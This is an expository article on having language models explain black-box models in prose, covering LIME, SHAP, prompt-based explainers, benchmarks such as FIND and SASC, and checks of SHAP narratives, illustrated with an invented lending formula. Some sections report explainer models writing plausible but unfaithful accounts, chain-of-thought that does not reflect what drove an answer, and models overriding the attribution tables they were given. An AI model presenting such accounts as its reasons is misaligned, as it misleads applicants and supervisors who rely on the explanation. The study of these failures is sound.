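# Explaining black-box models with text written by language models: methods, fidelity, and grounding in symbolic models

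## What it means to explain a black-box model in words

A black-box model is a computer model whose outputs people can observe but whose internal computation they cannot follow, either because a company keeps the code private or because the model is too large and complex to read. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) built a credit-risk model from four large collections of decision trees, a neural network, and a second, small network that combines the five outputs. They have full access to the model, but a loan officer could not tell from its parameters why one applicant was rated a bad risk.

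Explaining a black-box model in words means writing a text that states why it produced a given output. The demand for such explanations is partly legal. Pratama and Tseng note that in most jurisdictions a declined applicant has a right to know why, and that the supervisor wants to know whether the stated reason is the real one. A language model now often writes the explanation. Language models are programs that compute which word is likely to come next, and after training on very large amounts of text they can write fluent prose on request. The language model that writes the explanation is called the explainer, and the model it explains is called the target model. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) describes language models as black boxes too, so this method uses one black box to explain another.

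The alternative is to replace the black box with a symbolic model, which is written as rules, a decision tree, a formula, logic or code that a person can read and a machine can run. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues for models that are interpretable by design and warns that explaining black boxes instead is likely to perpetuate bad practices. Lenders who follow this advice may lose accuracy. On 6,517 test applications, Pratama and Tseng's model wrongly flagged 40 good borrowers, while logistic regression wrongly flagged 570. Logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the applicant's features, was the only readable model among the eight they compared. The comparison covers only one dataset and one readable model, and a better formula might have closed much of the gap.

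Grounding is a middle course. It keeps the black box but uses a symbolic model, or some other computed record of the target's behaviour, to restrict or check the explainer's text.

### A lending model with a known answer

An invented lender makes the terms concrete. Its model uses three facts about an applicant. L is the number of late payments, from 0 to 3. H is 1 if the applicant's debt is high and 0 otherwise. N is 1 if the applicant offers no collateral (property the lender could seize on default) and 0 if there is some. The model computes

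score = 2L + 3HN

and the lender refuses the loan at 5 or more. Because H and N multiply, high debt adds 3 points only when collateral is missing, and missing collateral adds nothing when debt is low. Only 16 different applicants are possible. The lender refuses six of them: the four with three late payments, and the two who have one or two late payments together with high debt and no collateral.

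An applicant with L = 2, H = 1 and N = 1 scores 4 + 3 = 7, so the lender refuses the loan. A language model might explain the refusal by writing, "We declined this application because of a history of late payments and a high level of debt." This explanation is fluent but omits collateral. With collateral, the same applicant would score 4 and get the loan, and pledging a car might be the easiest remedy. Someone acting on the explanation might instead pay down the debt, which would work (score 4), or wait for one late payment to drop off the record, which would not (score 5).

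The explainer in this example does not have the formula. At most it has query access, meaning it can send the model inputs and see the outputs. With only 16 possible applicants, the explainer could soon work out the whole model this way. A real credit model has far too many possible inputs for that, so people have built methods that probe one decision at a time.

### Surrogates and feature attributions

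These methods produce post hoc explanations, meaning that a separate procedure makes the explanation after the output already exists. One approach fits a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the target, either everywhere or near one input. The best-known local version is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. LIME makes many altered copies of the input by switching parts of it off, queries the target on each copy, gives more weight to the copies closest to the original, and fits a simple model to the results. Formally, it looks for the surrogate g that minimises

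L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the target, πₓ measures closeness to the input x, L (a loss here, not late payments) is the weighted error of g as an imitation of f, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The surrogate is usually a weighted sum of a few features. In one test Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a classifier that told posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The large weights fell on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that have nothing to do with either subject.

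A feature attribution is a number for each input feature that states its contribution to one output. LIME's weights are attributions of a kind. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed another kind, SHAP, which borrows the Shapley value from game theory. With F for the set of all features and f(S) for the model's expected output when only the features in S are known, the contribution of feature i is

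φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

summed over every set S that leaves i out. In words: reveal the features one at a time, in every possible order, note how far the output moves when feature i appears, and take the average. Lundberg and Lee show that only these values satisfy three conditions at once. The contributions must add up to the output (counting from a baseline), an absent feature must get zero, and a feature whose effect on the model grows must never lose credit for it.

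SHAP handles the unknown features by averaging over sample data. The lender example needs only one baseline applicant, who has collateral, low debt and no late payments, and scores 0. Revealing the two late payments adds 4 points in every order. Revealing high debt adds 3 points if the missing collateral is already known and nothing if it is not, which averages to 1.5. Collateral gets 1.5 by the same reasoning, and the three contributions add up to the applicant's score, 4 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 7.

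These numbers are correct but can still mislead. A reader who subtracts 1.5 from 7 to predict the score with collateral gets 5.5, another refusal, when the true score is 4. The attributions split a joint effect in half without showing that it was joint. A LIME surrogate fitted only to copies with one feature switched off would give debt and collateral 3 points each. That is right for either change alone, but it implies a drop of 6 points for both together, when the score really drops by 3. An explainer that starts from attributions inherits errors of this sort.

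### Where the words came from

Programs wrote explanations before language models could. Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, cite systems from 2004 and 2005 that turned simulation logs and machine-made plans into text. The simplest technique, still in use, is the template, a fixed sentence with gaps for a program to fill. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, use one that begins "The model mainly relies on the following sentences" and ends with the sentences that got the highest attributions. A template adds no claims beyond its own wording, but its number of gaps is fixed. If the lender's template has room for only two reasons, it must leave out either debt or collateral, which tie for second place at 1.5 each.

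In another line of work, researchers had people write explanations and trained a network to write similar ones. To build the *e-SNLI* dataset, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) took pairs of sentences labeled by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Over 6,000 online workers were shown pairs with their correct labels and explained why the labels were right. In one contradiction, one sentence describes an adult who "holds a stick" and the other describes an adult walking away empty-handed. The worker explained that holding a stick takes hands.

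These workers were arguing for the right answer, not explaining a model, and a network that learns from them learns to argue for answers too. Camburu and colleagues graded a sample of the networks' arguments by hand and found their quality uneven. When the network chose a label first and then explained it, about 35% of the explanations for correct labels were correct. When their best network wrote the explanation first and a second network chose the label from that text alone, the figure rose to about 64%, while label accuracy fell from roughly 84% to 82%. In the explain-first design, the label depends entirely on the text, but how the first network came to write that text is still unclear.

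Ehsan and colleagues were more open about the gap. They explained the moves of an agent playing the arcade game *Frogger* with a method they called "rationalization", which explains the agent's behaviour as if a human had done it. Twelve people thought aloud while playing, which gave 225 remarks, each paired with a move. The researchers generalised these pairs into a grammar of typical remarks and trained a translation network on the grammar's output. The network received each move and the board before and after it, but not the values the agent used to rank its moves. The researchers state that the texts need not reflect the agent's actual decision process.

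Viewers watched three robots play in exactly the same way. One gave rationalizations, one only announced its moves, and one printed its utility values. Viewers found the rationalizations more satisfying, although the utility values were presumably closest to how the agent chose. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), a later look back at the project, reports that there were 53 viewers. The follow-up, *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), again tested whether people found the texts plausible.

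General-purpose language models remove the need to collect players' remarks. A developer writes an instruction, called a prompt, and the language model returns a paragraph. Hong and Roth gave one the top-ranked evidence and told it to rewrite this as a single sentence without adding information. Pratama and Tseng gave another the applicant's profile and the four strongest attributions. But the narration will be fluent whether or not it is true, a problem that *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) treats as a premise.

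### Reasoning about another model, and about one's own answer

Language models often write out intermediate steps before they answer. Such text plays two roles in this field, and people confuse them.

Suppose a language model is given a list of the lender's past decisions and reasons in writing that collateral matters, because two applicants differed only in collateral and only one got the loan. These steps are an argument about another model, the lender's formula, and anyone with the list can check them line by line. The applicant needs the conclusion to be true of that formula, and it hardly matters to them whether the steps also record what went on inside the language model.

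Now suppose the lender replaces the formula with a language model that judges applications directly. The model writes "two late payments, high debt, the risk is too great" and then "refused". The reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer is called chain-of-thought, and the lender may want to send it to the applicant as the reason for the refusal. The explainer and the target are then the same model, and the text is a self-explanation. The main question is whether the steps record what produced the answer.

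Surveys do not always distinguish a model's written reasoning from its computation. Bilal, Ebert and Lin (2025), in *LLMs for Explainable AI*, classify chain-of-thought as "intrinsic interpretability", a category for models that people can understand by design. This assumes that the written steps are the computation. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that researchers introduced chain-of-thought mainly to make answers more accurate, and reviews experiments in which the steps did not reflect what drove the answer.

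A self-explanation can also come after the answer, when someone asks the model to justify it. Hong and Roth treat this as a separate type, which makes sense because an explanation written after the answer cannot have influenced it, while one written before may have.

### Plausible, faithful, and true to the outputs

A text that explains a model can be judged by its plausibility or its faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a reader, and faithfulness is how accurately it reports what produced the output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticize researchers for conflating the two. They describe a judge who reads a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst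 case.

Fidelity is narrower and refers to how closely the behaviour an explanation implies matches the target's actual outputs. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) defines it in much the same way. If the explanation is a runnable model, such as a decision tree, one can run it and the target on the same inputs and count how often they agree. For a text explanation, Jacovi and Goldberg describe having people predict the outputs from the text and the input, without access to the model. Usage is inconsistent, though, since Ribeiro and colleagues, and Lundberg and Lee after them, write "faithful" when they mean that a surrogate's outputs match the target's.

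A text can be plausible without being either of the other things. If the lender's formula were 2L + 3H, with no role for collateral, the applicant would still score 7 and the lender would still refuse. The sentence about late payments and high debt would then be a fair account of the decision, which it was not under the original formula. But everything the applicant sees, including that sentence, would be the same. The sentence would also be just as plausible, because plausibility depends on the text and on what the reader already believes about loans, and neither changes when the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality has no place in a test of faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

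Pratama and Tseng found the same kind of failure in their own system. Their model predicted a 94% chance of default for an applicant who earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow $92,000. The attributions showed that the size of the loan was the main driver by a wide margin. The generated paragraph left out the loan size and attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and plan to fund a venture, although the attributions showed all three lowering the risk. Pratama and Tseng judged that the paragraph would pass casual review. This was a single case with a small language model (2.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems), so it gives no failure rate. It does show that a language model can be given the correct numbers and still write a wrong explanation.

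An explanation can also match a model's decisions (fidelity) without describing how the model reaches them (faithfulness). For example, one rule refuses anyone with three late payments, and anyone with at least one late payment, high debt and no collateral. It matches the lender's decision for all 16 applicants, so its fidelity is perfect. But the lender's model adds up points and compares the total with 5, and the rule doesn't mention points. The difference is probably harmless for the applicant, but an engineer couldn't use the rule to work out what would happen if the lender moved the threshold to 6.

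Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation of a complex model will ever be strictly faithful, since an explanation simplifies and so loses something. They would rather researchers ask how faithful a method is for particular tasks and inputs. For example, if the sentence about late payments and high debt is read as a claim about people with two late payments and high debt, it gives the right decision only for those without collateral.

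## Asking a language model to infer the explanation from inputs and outputs

The most direct way to get an explanation from a language model is to show it some of the target's inputs and outputs, or only a description of the target's task, and ask what drives the output. For the invented lender, the language model might get a dozen past applications with the decision on each, and would have to work out from them how late payments, debt and collateral combine. Nobody fits a surrogate or computes attributions first, so the language model has to do the statistical work itself while it writes.

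### Sixteen neighbours in a prompt

In *Are Language Models Post Hoc Explainers?*, Kroeger, Ley and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this idea. They call their method In-Context Explainers, after in-context learning, a language model's ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt without further training.

The procedure starts like LIME. The researchers take the input x that they want to explain, add a small random amount δ to every feature, and query the target on the result, x′ = x + δ. They keep 16 of these neighbours, favouring the ones on which the target was most confident. They then write the neighbours into a prompt as text, with the features labelled A, B, C and so on, instead of fitting a weighted sum as LIME would. They tried listing the altered inputs with their outputs, and also listing only the changes in input and output. Listing only the changes worked better,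 probably because the language model doesn't have to calculate them itself.

They wrote three kinds of prompt:

- The free prompt tells the language model to think about the question, explain its reasoning, and finish with a ranked list of the most important features.
- The guided prompt takes it through the features one at a time. It rates each from 0 to 100 and slots it into a running ranking.
- The imitation prompt contains no neighbours. Its examples are other inputs, each with the target's output and the ranking that an existing method such as LIME produced for it, and the language model supplies the ranking for a new input.

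Kroeger and colleagues tested the prompts mainly with GPT-4, on 100 inputs from each of four datasets: blood donors (4 features), defendants on bail (6), credit card customers (10) and census records (13). The models to be explained were logistic regressions and small neural networks.

They graded the lists with four scores, including feature agreement and rank agreement. Feature agreement is the share of the explanation's top k features that also appear in the top k of a reference ranking. Rank agreement counts a feature only if it also has the same position in both lists. Suppose the reference ranking for the lender is late payments, collateral, debt, and the explainer's ranking is late payments, debt, collateral. At k = 2, both scores are 1/2. At k = 3, feature agreement is 1 and rank agreement is 1/3.

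A logistic regression has a natural reference ranking, the size of its coefficients, but a neural network has none. For networks the researchers used two scores that need only queries:

prediction gap = average of |f(x) − f(x′)|

The prediction gap on important features uses an x′ with a little random noise added to only the top k features, so a good list gives a large gap. The gap on unimportant features uses an x′ with every feature changed except the top k, so a good list gives a small gap. All four scores are averages over lists of one to three features.

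| Method | Feature agreement, blood | Feature agreement, bail | Gap on important features, blood | Gap on important features, bail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.115 | 0.149 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.116 | 0.149 |
| GPT-4, guided prompt | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.104 | 0.146 |
| SHAP | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.098 | 0.122 |
| Random list | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.090 | 0.092 |

The agreement columns are for logistic regression, and the gap columns are for a neural network. The gradient method needs more than query access because it uses the target model's internals to compute how fast the output changes with each feature.

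Kroeger and colleagues conclude that language models perform on par with existing explainers. The results on the bail network support this, since GPT-4's gap of 0.146 is almost the same as LIME's. The results on the regressions support it less well, because LIME and the gradient method are nearly perfect there and GPT-4 is not. But LIME normally used 1,000 neighbours, and when the researchers cut this to 16, it did about as well as GPT-4.

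The win over SHAP means little because SHAP was scored against a regression's coefficients, which it doesn't measure. Coefficients measure how sensitive the output is to each feature, which is exactly what a gradient method computes. SHAP values measure each feature's contribution relative to a baseline, so an applicant with no late payments can get a value near zero for late payments even if that feature has the largest coefficient.

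The imitation prompt got the best scores, with a feature agreement of 0.997 on the bail regression when its examples came from the gradient method. But a linear model has the same coefficients for every input, so the gradient ranking never changes, and the language model could score well by copying it from the examples. The prompt also requires running the existing method first to produce those examples.

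Even a perfect ranked list contains much less information than a verbal account. From "late payments, debt, collateral", the applicant can't learn whether more debt helps or hurts, how much would have to change, or that debt matters only when there is no collateral. GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning before each list, but the researchers graded only the list, so their scores don't measure whether the reasoning was right.

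### The same question put to newer models

These results are old by the standards of language models, and Kroeger and colleagues found that later versions of GPT-4 scored higher. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk Models?*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a similar task to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the older GPT-4-turbo. Instead of perturbed neighbours, the models saw one borrower's 24 features under their real names, the predicted chance of default and the loan's actual outcome. They had to name the four features that mattered most.

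The models to be explained were a logistic regression and XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. For XGBoost, the average overlap with the four features with the highest SHAP values was 23% for Claude, 21% for GPT-4-turbo and 10% for Gemini. Four features drawn at random from 24 would overlap by 17% on average. For the regression, the reference was each coefficient multiplied by the borrower's value for that feature. The overlap there was 6% for Claude and 7% for Gemini, well below chance.

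Two worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-4-turbo to 52% and Claude to 42% on the regression, but they reached only 38% and 32% on XGBoost. Geng and colleagues suggest that two examples can't convey a tree model's reasons because those reasons vary too much from borrower to borrower. When they supplied the correct ranking, the language models copied it almost without error. A separate method, narrating attributions, starts from this result.

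Their result is weaker evidence against newer models than it looks. Without neighbours, any explainer given a single borrower and a single probability would have had to guess which features the target used. The experiment shows that language models in that position still produce a confident list of features.

A pilot in *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) had GPT-5.4, with its reasoning mode off, rank all the features in 40 cases from each of two tasks, and then perturbed every feature to measure its effect. In an advisor-recommendation task, the top three features had more effect on average than the next three. But in 55% of responses, at least one lower-ranked feature had a stronger effect than the weakest of the top three. In a prompt-monitoring task, the fourth-ranked feature had, on average, over three times the effect of the third. The pilot is small, and the paper describes it as exploratory.

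### Describing an unknown function

A verbal description is harder to grade than a list, because someone has to know the right answer. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) solves this with a benchmark of over 2,000 black-box functions that the researchers built themselves, so the definitions are known. Some map numbers to numbers, some alter strings of letters, some score how closely a word relates to a hidden concept, and some look up facts, such as the capital of a country. Many have a planted irregularity. For example, one function returns a country's capital unless the country is in South America, in which case it returns "undefined".

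The explainer had to describe each function in words, and functions on numbers and strings in code as well. In one setting, it got a fixed set of examples. In another, it chose its own inputs, saw the outputs and tried again, like a simple version of the agents that query a target at will. A third setting combined the two.

The code was easy to grade. For numeric functions, with f as the true function and g as the explainer's version, the researchers required

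average of (f(x) − g(x))² / average of f(x)² < 0.1

over inputs from −128 to 128. For descriptions in words, a second language model read the text and picked which of three examples matched it, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

GPT-4 was the best explainer, but it failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately when it chose its own inputs. Its code passed for 33% of numeric functions and 23% of string functions. Its verbal descriptions of the same string functions scored 82% on a test that involved choosing among three examples. This test is lenient, because a description can pass it while omitting a step that the code would need. Relying on verbal explanations is therefore risky, since a description can be good enough to identify a function but too vague to predict its output.

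The explainers mostly missed small regions where a function behaved differently, and they searched too narrowly. They tended to begin with everyday words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to arachnids. Giving GPT-4 a few good examples to start with raised its score on hidden concepts from 56% to 89%. The weakest explainers, two versions of Llama 2, often invented outputs without running the function.

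A system called SASC, short for "summarize and score", makes the search less dependent on the language model's choices. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*, built it for text modules, meaning any function that takes a text and returns a number. SASC first runs the module on every three-word phrase in a large collection of text. It draws 30 phrases at random from the 50 with the highest outputs, and a language model summarises them into five candidate explanations. The language model then writes ten sentences that fit each candidate and ten that don't, and SASC computes

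explanation score = average of f(fitting text) − average of f(other text)

in units of the module's standard deviation. The candidate with the highest score wins. The second step matters because it tests the words against the module. An explanation that merely sounds right will produce sentences to which the module does not respond.

Singh and colleagues tried SASC on 54 modules built to respond to a known theme. It recovered the theme 88% of the time, compared with 75% when they skipped the scoring step. Accuracy fell to 67% when the phrases came from an unrelated collection of text, and to 68% with random noise in the module's outputs. Some misses were close, such as "negative language and criticism" for a module that responded to derogatory text. Others were useless, such as "language" for a module that responded to ungrammatical text.

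SASC describes only what makes the output highest. Applied to the lender's model, it might report "many late payments, high debt and no collateral", which describes the worst applicants but doesn't help someone near the threshold. SASC also assumes that a short phrase can describe the module. FIND's functions with planted exceptions violate that assumption, and a real credit model probably does too.

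### Grading answers with exact probabilities

Explainers also work from a description of the target's task, especially when the target is a policy (a rule that picks an action in each situation). Researchers describe a game or control problem to the explainer, give it the current state, and ask why the policy acted as it did. To judge the answer, they need facts about the environment, such as how likely a move is to end in disaster.

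Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, computed those facts exactly. They wrote each environment as a Markov decision process, which lists the states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads to each next state. A model checker, a program that works through every reachable state, then calculated the following:

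- V(s), the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal from state s
- Q(s, a), the same probability after taking action a first and acting optimally from then on
- D(s), the lowest achievable probability of ending up somewhere unsafe

The seven environments were a slippery grid with holes, the wolf, goat and cabbage river crossing, a water-measuring puzzle, a delivery task, a stock market, a job shop with deadlines and a dam. The language model read a description of the environment and a state, and answered in a fixed format that a program could grade. Some queries were about how likely success was from a single state, or whether that state was a bottleneck, meaning that every successful run must pass through it. Others required the best action, the worst action or a full ranking of the actions. The rest were about whether a set of states contained a bottleneck or a dead end, or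 which of two states was safer, more promising or the bottleneck. Gross and Spieker chose up to 20 cases per query type and favoured hard ones, such as pairs of states with nearly equal chances of success.

Qwen3.5, a model that reasons step by step, scored 85%. Gemma 4 31B scored 70%, and Gemma 3 1B, which has only about a billion parameters, scored 43%, below the 51% from random answers. Results varied widely between environments. Qwen3.5 scored 99% on the river crossing and 98% on the water puzzle, both classic puzzles that may have been in its training data, but only 59% on the job shop, where random answers scored 53%.

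These figures are averages of averages, with every query type in an environment weighted equally. In four of the seven environments, every answerer, including the random one, scored exactly 0 or 1 on "more promising" and "safer", which suggests that those scores were computed from only one or a few cases. If those two query types are dropped in all seven environments, the small model averages about 49% and random answers about 47%. The small model's ranking below random therefore depends on those queries, although it is clearly no better than guessing. The two larger models lead with or without them.

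The test covers knowledge of the environment, which Gross and Spieker call a necessary condition for faithful explanation. They argue that any explanation of a decision breaks down into claims about the environment, such as "that move leads to a dead end", and that an explainer that gets these wrong cannot explain any policy correctly. This holds for explanations that appeal to consequences, but not for all explanations. An explainer that knows nothing about the ice could still faithfully report that "this policy always moves right".

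Passing the test is also far from sufficient, because the queries concern optimal behaviour and no explainer had to explain what a given policy did. A language model could score 100% and then explain a bad policy's mistake by inventing a good reason for it. Gross and Spieker note that queries about a fixed policy would fit the same scheme.

### Why the answers go wrong

One source of error is the small number of samples. Suppose the lender's explainer is given eight past applicants, and all of those with high debt also lack collateral. 2L + 3HN and 2L + 3H give identical scores for these eight, so the explainer cannot determine from them which formula is correct, however well it reasons.

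Something similar happened in a reply that Kroeger and colleagues print as incorrect. GPT-4 ranked the blood donor features A, B, C, D, and the true order was A, C, B, D. But in at least eleven of the examples it saw, A and B happened to change in opposite directions, so B looked about as informative as A. GPT-4's ranking was reasonable given those examples. More samples would fix this for LIME, which became more accurate as the number of samples grew. GPT-4 became less accurate, and Kroeger and colleagues suspect that it struggled with the longer prompts.

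Feature names create a second problem, because a language model has read a lot about loans and can say what usually matters before it sees any data. One prompt in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025), which studies language models that classify financial records, gives the model only the task and one feature's name, and the model must say whether the feature's impact will be positive, neutral or negative. It can answer only from general knowledge. Geng and colleagues think their explainers relied on the same kind of knowledge, which would explain why the lists fitted XGBoost, the more accurate model, better than the regression. Such an explainer does well when the target model behaves as an expert would expect, but it fails when the target follows an odd or unfair rule, which is when an explanation is most needed.

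Kroeger and colleagues removed that source of bias by labeling the features with letters, but GPT-4 then relied on alphabetical order. In the bail regression, several features were almost equally important, and GPT-4 with the free prompt correctly named the top one in about 1% of cases, compared with 13% for a random pick.

Weak arithmetic is the third source. One of FIND's numeric functions stays at 9.7, drops steeply around x = 6, and then stays at 0.7. GPT-4 queried every whole number from −50 to 50 and received 8.05 at x = 5 and 3.81 at x = 6. These results were enough to locate the drop, but GPT-4 wrote that it lies between −6 and 0.

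Language models can also miscount. Kroeger and colleagues also had GPT-4 explain a classifier that labels reviews as positive or negative. They showed GPT-4 which words they had removed from "It looked like a wonderful story" and whether the label changed. GPT-4 ranked "it" as the most important word, saying that its removal had changed the output "both times", but the prompt removes "it" more than half a dozen times. *Mental Modeling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models* (2024) lists mathematical mistakes as a separate type of error in language models' judgments of a trained agent's moves, alongside faulty logic and misread history.

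Newer models are better at arithmetic, and a program can do the arithmetic for them, but a model can still name the wrong cause when its inputs are correct. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) tested two language models on the decisions of an agent controlled by a behaviour tree, a branching set of rules for choosing actions. Although the prompts contained all the necessary information, even the larger model often failed to name the cause, especially when cause and effect were several steps apart.

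## Turning feature attributions into prose

A program can compute SHAP values for one decision about an applicant, select the features with the largest values, and put them into a prompt along with the applicant's details. The language model then writes a paragraph from the prompt, so it only has to describe a few numbers correctly and doesn't have to work out what drove the decision.

David Martens and colleagues introduced prose explanations of SHAP values under the name SHAPstories. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) report in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* that readers preferred them to SHAP values alone. Explingo, a system by Zytek and colleagues, adds a second language model that grades the first one's text, as He and Martens (2026) describe in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*. Much of the evidence on how accurate these texts are comes from Martens's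 own group at the University of Antwerp.

### What goes into the prompt

Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, modelled their prompt on SHAPstories. The prompt describes the task and the dataset, explains what SHAP values are, and gives the predicted probability. A table then lists the four features with the largest SHAP values, positive or negative, with each feature's name, SHAP value, value in this case, average over the training data and short description. The researchers ask the language model for a story of about ten sentences that makes clear which way each feature pushed the prediction and how important it was, with a short suggestion of why each feature might matter.

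One of Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues' target models predicts whether a football team will win the man-of-the-match award. One team had scored two goals (average 1.3, SHAP value 0.134) but made only eight attempts on goal (average 12.3, SHAP value −0.051). The resulting narrative gave the team a 55% chance, named the goals as a main reason, and added that scoring is a key factor in a team's performance. That last remark does not come from the SHAP table. It is general knowledge about football and may have no counterpart in the target model. The researchers call such remarks assumptions.

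For the invented lender, the table has three rows. The score is still 2L + 3HN, with a refusal at 5 or more.

| Feature | SHAP value | This applicant | Reference applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | +4 | 2 | 0 |
| High debt | +1.5 | yes | no |
| No collateral | +1.5 | yes | no |

A good explainer might write: "Your score was 7, and we refuse loans at 5 or more. Your two late payments counted most, adding 4 points. High debt and missing collateral added 1.5 points each. Without collateral, a lender has nothing to sell if the borrower stops paying." The first three sentences of this explanation restate the table, and the fourth is an assumption.

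Van den Bulck and colleagues include more in their prompt, listing all of the applicant's features, each with its average or distribution among accepted applicants. One of their narratives could therefore tell a borrower that a 48-month loan was much longer than the 18 months typical of approved loans. This is useful to the borrower, but the SHAP value probably reflects a different comparison, since SHAP normally measures a feature against an average over all the data.

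*NEURON* (Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues, 2026) explains models that predict whether patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital. The explainer gets the SHAP values together with the patient's clinical notes, a hand-written set of medical knowledge, and concepts from SNOMED CT, a standard vocabulary of clinical terms. On measures of explanation quality meant to reflect human judgement, the texts scored 0.807, compared with 0.558 for the SHAP output alone. But the predictive models never receive the notes, so a sentence based on the notes can be true of the patient without being a reason for the prediction.

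A language model must at least be able to copy such a table. In the credit-risk study by Geng and colleagues, language models that had to guess the important features mostly guessed wrong. In the study's other test, the models were given the correct ranking of all 24 features and told to reproduce it without reordering, renaming or explaining anything. Their 3,000 outputs contained one error, a changed feature name. This is a good result, but the task was narrow. The lists contained no signs or amounts, and the models were told not to write prose, so the test could not detect an explainer that names the right feature but gets its direction wrong.

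### Checking the paragraph against the table

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues automated the check with a second language model, the extractor. It reads the finished narrative and a list of all the target's features, but not the SHAP table. For each feature that the narrative mentions, it returns four things: the rank the text implies, the sign (whether the feature raised or lowered the prediction), the feature's value if the text states one, and the assumption. An ordinary program then compares the first three with the table and computes

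accuracy = correct claims / claims the extractor could identify

separately for ranks, signs and values. A narrative that never states a value loses nothing for it. Swapping two neighbouring features counts as two rank errors, so rank accuracy looks worse than a reader might judge the text to be.

The lending paragraph passes the checks for signs and values. Its ranks are harder to check because debt and collateral tie at 1.5, so the program would have to accept them in either order.

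The extractor can make mistakes too, so Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested it for both missed errors and false alarms. They shuffled the SHAP values among the features before generating 60 narratives, and the check flagged all 60. Of 60 narratives they wrote themselves, it flagged eight. Seven of these turned out to contain real errors or ambiguous wording, and one was a false alarm. The first test was fairly easy, though, because a shuffled table usually produces several errors in one narrative and the check had to find only one. Catching a single reversed sign in an otherwise correct narrative would be harder.

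They used this check to compare GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large and Llama 3 70B on 60 predictions about football matches, loans and students. In four runs, sign accuracy was between 96% and almost 100% for every language model. The researchers' own narratives scored about 97%. Rank accuracy varied more, from 82% for Llama to between 90% and 98% for GPT-4o. A shorter prompt with the same data but fewer instructions lowered sign accuracy for all four language models, in one case to 77%.

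Comparing a narrative with a human-written one about the same prediction is a poor substitute for this check, because a narrative with the wrong directions still uses nearly all the same words. When Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues reversed every sign in the table, the similarity between the generated and human texts (where 1 means identical) fell by at most about 0.01, from about 0.92.

Nobody has found a good automatic check for the assumptions. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model. When they rewrote 47 assumptions by hand to make them unreasonable, perplexity rose for 42 of them. But it did not rise reliably when the explainer was given a false table to justify, and for two of the four language models it fell. They suggest that a language model prompted to justify an odd claim produces the most plausible justification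 it can. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens later tried the same measure, got uninformative results and dropped it.

### Errors that sound right

Language models given the reversed tables often ignored them and wrote the true direction of a feature's effect. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had flipped every sign and inverted the order of importance, so an explainer that followed the false table exactly would score 0 against the true one. Allowing for ordinary mistakes, they expected a sign accuracy of about 4%, but it was between 15% and 31%. In the student data, the models contradicted the false table most on the number of courses a student had failed before. The table sometimes presented past failures as an advantage, and the models often wrote the opposite.

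The correction made the explanation accurate here only because the researchers had falsified the table. If a real target model treats past failures as an advantage, perhaps because of a fault in its training data, the same kind of correction would hide the fault from readers of the explanation. Geng and colleagues propose a similar test with shuffled rankings for credit models, but have not run it.

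Pratama and Tseng encountered the problem in the case of the $92,000 loan, without falsifying anything. Their prompt had given the sign of each attribution, told the language model to use at least three named features, and forbidden numerals. They partly blame the attributions for the reversed directions. SHAP and LIME agreed on eight of the ten most important features but only weakly on their order, and the direction of income's effect was split almost evenly across applicants. A mixed sign can be correct, because a low income should raise the risk and a high one lower it, but it means that an explainer cannot rely on a rule such as "income lowers risk". Their system applied every restriction before the text was generated, and they conclude that someone has to check the text afterwards.

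Van den Bulck and colleagues measured these errors on a larger scale. They trained random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, to predict bad credit, employees leaving their jobs, students failing and law students failing the bar exam. From each of the four datasets, they took 100 people for whom the prediction led to an unfavourable decision. Five language models then explained each decision using its three largest SHAP values. The extractor came from a company that had made none of the five. The researchers checked 100 of its extractions by hand and found that 94 were fully correct.

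| Language model | Value accuracy | Sign accuracy | Rank accuracy | Sign accuracy, German credit data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% | 98.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% | 92.7% |
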